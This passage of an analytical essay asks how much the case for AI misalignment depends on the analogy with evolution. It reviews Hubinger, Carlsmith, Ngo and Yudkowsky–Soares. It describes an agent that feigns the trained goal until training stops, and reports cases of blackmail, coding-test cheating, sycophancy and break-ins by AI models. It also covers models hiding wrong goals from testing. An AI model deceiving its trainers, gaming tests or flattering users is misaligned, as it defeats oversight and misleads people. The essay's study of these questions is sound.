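A small calculation shows how much double counting matters. Suppose that someone who has not yet thought about evolution puts the chance that a future AI system will have a seriously wrong goal at 25%. Suppose also that, if the analogy between evolution and gradient descent holds, the human outcome favours misalignment by 4 to 1. If the analogy fails, the human outcome is uninformative, which is a ratio of 1 to 1. If the analogy holds with probability $r$, the overall ratio is

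$$4r + (1-r) = 1+3r$$

A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3, so the new odds are $(1+3r)/3$. Suppose each doubt leaves an 80% chance that the analogy holds.

| Doubts about the analogy | Value of $r$ | Chance of a seriously wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 57% |
| One doubt shared by all five differences | 0.8 | 53% |
| Two independent doubts | 0.64 | 49% |
| Five independent doubts | 0.33 | 40% |
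| Analogy worthless | 0 | 25% |

All of these inputs are invented, and someone who began at 5% or 60% would get very different answers. The pattern is more useful than the numbers, and it is that the estimate falls further when the five differences count as more separate doubts. Treating them as independent lowers the estimate from 57% to 40%, while treating them as a single doubt lowers it only to 53%. Treating them as two doubts, which seems closer to the truth, lowers it to 49%.

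The calculation also confirms that evolution can't justify near certainty. To get from 25% to 95%, someone with no doubts about the analogy would need evidence that favours misalignment by 57 to 1, and someone with two independent doubts would need about 89 to 1. It is also easy to double-count evolution, since anyone who arrived at 25% partly by thinking about contraception has already used the human case.

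The model can't represent a difference that raises the risk, which is a serious flaw. Lowering $r$ only moves the answer back towards 25%. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that sincere kindness is less likely because gradient descent isn't constrained by a small genome. Someone who accepts this should trust the analogy less and start with a higher estimate. If $r$ falls to 0.8 and the starting figure rises to 35%, the result is 65%, which is more than the 57% that came from having no doubts about the analogy.

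Supervision can also have the opposite effect. If developers' ability to choose what to reward lowers the starting figure to 15%, the same value of $r$ gives 38%. These changes are much larger than the four-point change from one doubt about the analogy. So a concession can affect the conclusion mostly through what it implies about AI directly, and much less by weakening the comparison with humans.

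### The works without evolution

We can also test how much a work relies on evolution by deleting every mention of it and reading what is left. Hubinger and colleagues promise "more careful arguments" than their analogy to evolution, and most of those arguments don't need the analogy.

They also illustrate deceptive alignment with a simple example of an agent in a grid of nine squares. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. It will run five times, and training can change it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B in either of those, training makes it want A from then on, so it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three runs. An agent that knows all this will go to A until training ends.

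The arithmetic doesn't depend on biology, but the example assumes that the agent already has the wrong goal, cares about later runs and knows when the changes will stop. To explain how a system might learn about its own training, Hubinger and colleagues point out that humans discovered evolution by studying the world, so the analogy with evolution reappears in one of the more careful arguments.

This step now has better evidence. In 2023 Ngo and colleagues gave GPT-4 two-choice questions about itself, such as whether reading-comprehension questions or handwritten digits were more relevant to its training. It got 85% right. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 reasoned about whether their surroundings were a simulation, though they reached the wrong answer.

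Without evolution, Hubinger and colleagues lose the examples of the stubbed toe and the early humans who couldn't know about DNA. The loss is small, because these are the examples in which evolution differs most from gradient descent. The rest of their argument still firmly supports the possibility of a mismatch. Their case for a mismatch by default rests mainly on counting. If many goals fit the training data equally well, most of those goals are wrong. Hubinger and colleagues don't claim near certainty, and they say it is unknown whether future systems will contain dangerous mesa-optimizers.

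Carlsmith argues that AI systems may have wrong goals and that systems with wrong goals will tend to seek power. The second claim doesn't rely on the comparison with evolution, and in a footnote he denies that he is inferring AI power-seeking from human power-seeking. To show how useful power is, he describes a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of AI agents. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

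He does use human behaviour to answer the objection that most people aren't very power-hungry. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, he says, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is an intuition about evolved creatures, so the denial in the footnote doesn't quite settle the matter. But he uses it only to show that humans are compatible with his view, and he lists the step from wrong goals to power-seeking as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

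*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing examples outside toy settings. The Claude models' break-ins since then are alarming, but they aren't a clear case of a system gathering power for a goal of its own.

The concessions weaken Carlsmith's argument about wrong goals more. His main cases are humans, the simulated agents that loved trees, and an agent that learns to find a green arrow because the exit of every training maze has one. The first two come from selection, and the third is hypothetical. He also describes a real boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same green blocks for points, but there the score itself was wrong. Without evolution, his discussion contains no real example of a system that learned the wrong goal from the right score.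 The argument therefore relied on evolution for real examples in 2021, but the key-collecting agents have since provided one.

Ngo and colleagues lose almost nothing. They expect AI systems to learn goals that went together with reward consistently, and they describe three ways in which such a goal could be a bad one:

1. The rewards are wrong in the same way across many tasks. If raters often hold false beliefs, a model may learn to be convincing instead of truthful.
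2. The model fixes on the mechanism that delivers the reward, such as the number its supervisor records.
3. Something irrelevant keeps going along with the reward. Many tasks require acquiring resources, for example, so a model may come to want resources in general.

Only the last of these mentions evolution, and they think any one of the three could be enough. The concessions can even make the first one worse. If gradient descent follows its score more closely than natural selection did, and the score rewards convincing falsehoods, the resulting model will state falsehoods more convincingly.

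Human evolution plays a larger part in their argument that goals will grow in scope. People evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations. This repeats Ngo's 2020 argument, but they now add two points about AI models. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. "Follow instructions" may also be a simpler goal to represent than "follow instructions in English". Neither point shows that a model will develop worldwide ambitions, but both concern models trained by gradient descent, which are the systems the conclusion is about.

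They draw on evolution again in an endnote on why AI could far surpass humans. They write that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, whereas AI developers regularly make networks three times larger. The critic's objection to comparisons with chimpanzees applies here too, because culture may have supplied the abilities they attribute to brain size. But this claim is about how capable AI will become, so their three routes to bad goals don't depend on it.

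Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on evolution much more heavily. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses an analogy with biological evolution to argue against the idea that developers will get friendly AI if they keep selecting for friendly answers. Barnett and colleagues add that the chapter contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens observing Earth and more than 1,400 words of stories about an invented company and its AI, but effectively no experiments. If that description is fair, the chapter would have little besides fiction without the evolution analogy.

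The book's online supplement does give evidence, listing six kinds of bad behaviour by real AI systems. They include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a period in which ChatGPT flattered its users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is just what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues object that every item on the list is something humans do, and that such behaviour is rare.

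The objection works against the word "alien", but less well against the claim of a mismatch, because a model that blackmails an engineer is not doing what its developers wanted, even if the blackmail looks human. A commenter on their essay similarly noted that a person who became superintelligent could also be a disaster just by being selfish. So the six examples are decent evidence that mismatches happen, but no evidence that they are nearly certain. To show near-certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares still need the argument that most possible goals are bad.

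### Analogies against direct evidence

Some critics would skip this question because they think analogies with evolution are out of date. One of them compares using these analogies to predicting how many people will die in a war. The average of past wars is a sensible starting point when nothing else is known, but it hardly matters once someone knows which countries are fighting and what weapons they have. In 2005 evolution may have been among the best available guides to how trained systems would behave, but researchers can now train a system, change its surroundings and watch what it does.

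The underlying problem is how to choose a reference class, the group of similar cases used to estimate how likely something is. Evolution and gradient descent are both "optimization processes", but so is learning to ride a bicycle. Critics object that processes with the same label can work by different mechanisms, and that anyone can get the answer they like by choosing a suitable class.

For predicting how training will shape an AI's values, one critic gave roughly 60% of the weight to how individual people acquire values and 4% to how evolution shaped the species. The remaining 36% went to everything else, including economics and experiments on AI. Evolution got little weight partly because human evolution happened only once, while billions of people have grown up and can be studied. The critic later moved much of the weight to the AI experiments.

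Those billions of cases are less independent than they look, because nearly everyone has a similar reward system. The critic accepted that a snake with human intelligence and a human upbringing would probably value very different things. An AI system also lacks a human reward system, so human childhood may be a poor guide to what an AI system learns, even if the learning process is a closer match than evolution.

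Critics also complain that the analogy predicts nothing else about AI. It doesn't help anyone choose between Adam and AdamW, two popular versions of gradient descent, so they see no reason to trust it on whether AI will end the world. Defenders have answered with other parallels. Networks lose skills they are no longer trained on, much as species lose organs they no longer use. Networks trained to withstand hostile inputs often do worse on normal ones, just as bacteria that resist antibiotics do worse than ordinary bacteria when no antibiotics are present.

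These parallels are real, but people noticed them after they already knew how networks behave. For example, a critic pointed out that developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, while evolution has no such schedule. A defender replied that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA, so someone clever could have predicted it. That may be true, but if developers had found it best to raise the learning rate, someone clever could probably have found a parallel for that too. Comparisons with the brain have a better record, since they inspired several features of neural networks before anyone knew whether those features would work. Evolution did inspire evolution strategies, but these are an alternative to gradient descent and don't help explain it.

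The more careful defenders don't use the analogy to predict much, only as an existence proof that a mismatch can happen. This possibility is obvious once stated, but apparently some people don't accept it without an example. The example also draws attention to features of AI training that make misalignment more likely, such as scoring behaviour rather than motives. One defender says people can then stop thinking about evolution and argue about those features directly.

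This defence is sound, but it concedes a lot. If evolution only points to features that people can argue for directly, it adds no evidence once they have made those arguments, and its 4-to-1 ratio in the calculation should shrink towards 1 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues can accept this, but it is harder to accept for the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, who offers human evolution as his empirical evidence.

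Defenders of the theoretical arguments also fairly object that some of the direct evidence can't distinguish between the possibilities. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these systems repeatedly until they sounded friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence of what is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues find this absurd, and say that by the same reasoning a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody.

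The comparison with the colleague leaves out that people know from long experience that poisoners are rare, and that nobody selected the colleague from thousands of candidates for seeming generous. Good behaviour is still some evidence, though. Suppose that out of 100 possible AI systems, 60 have the right goal, 30 have a wrong goal and act on it openly, and 10 have a wrong goal and hide it. Testing catches the 30, so the share with a wrong goal falls from 40% to about 14% among the 70 that pass. But every remaining wrong goal is hidden, and more tests of the same kind won't find it.

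The starting figure of 10 matters most, and nobody knows what it should be. Human evolution is little help in estimating it, because early humans didn't know that selection was shaping them and so had no reason to hide anything from it. Researchers would do better to build models with known hidden goals and measure how often their methods find them.
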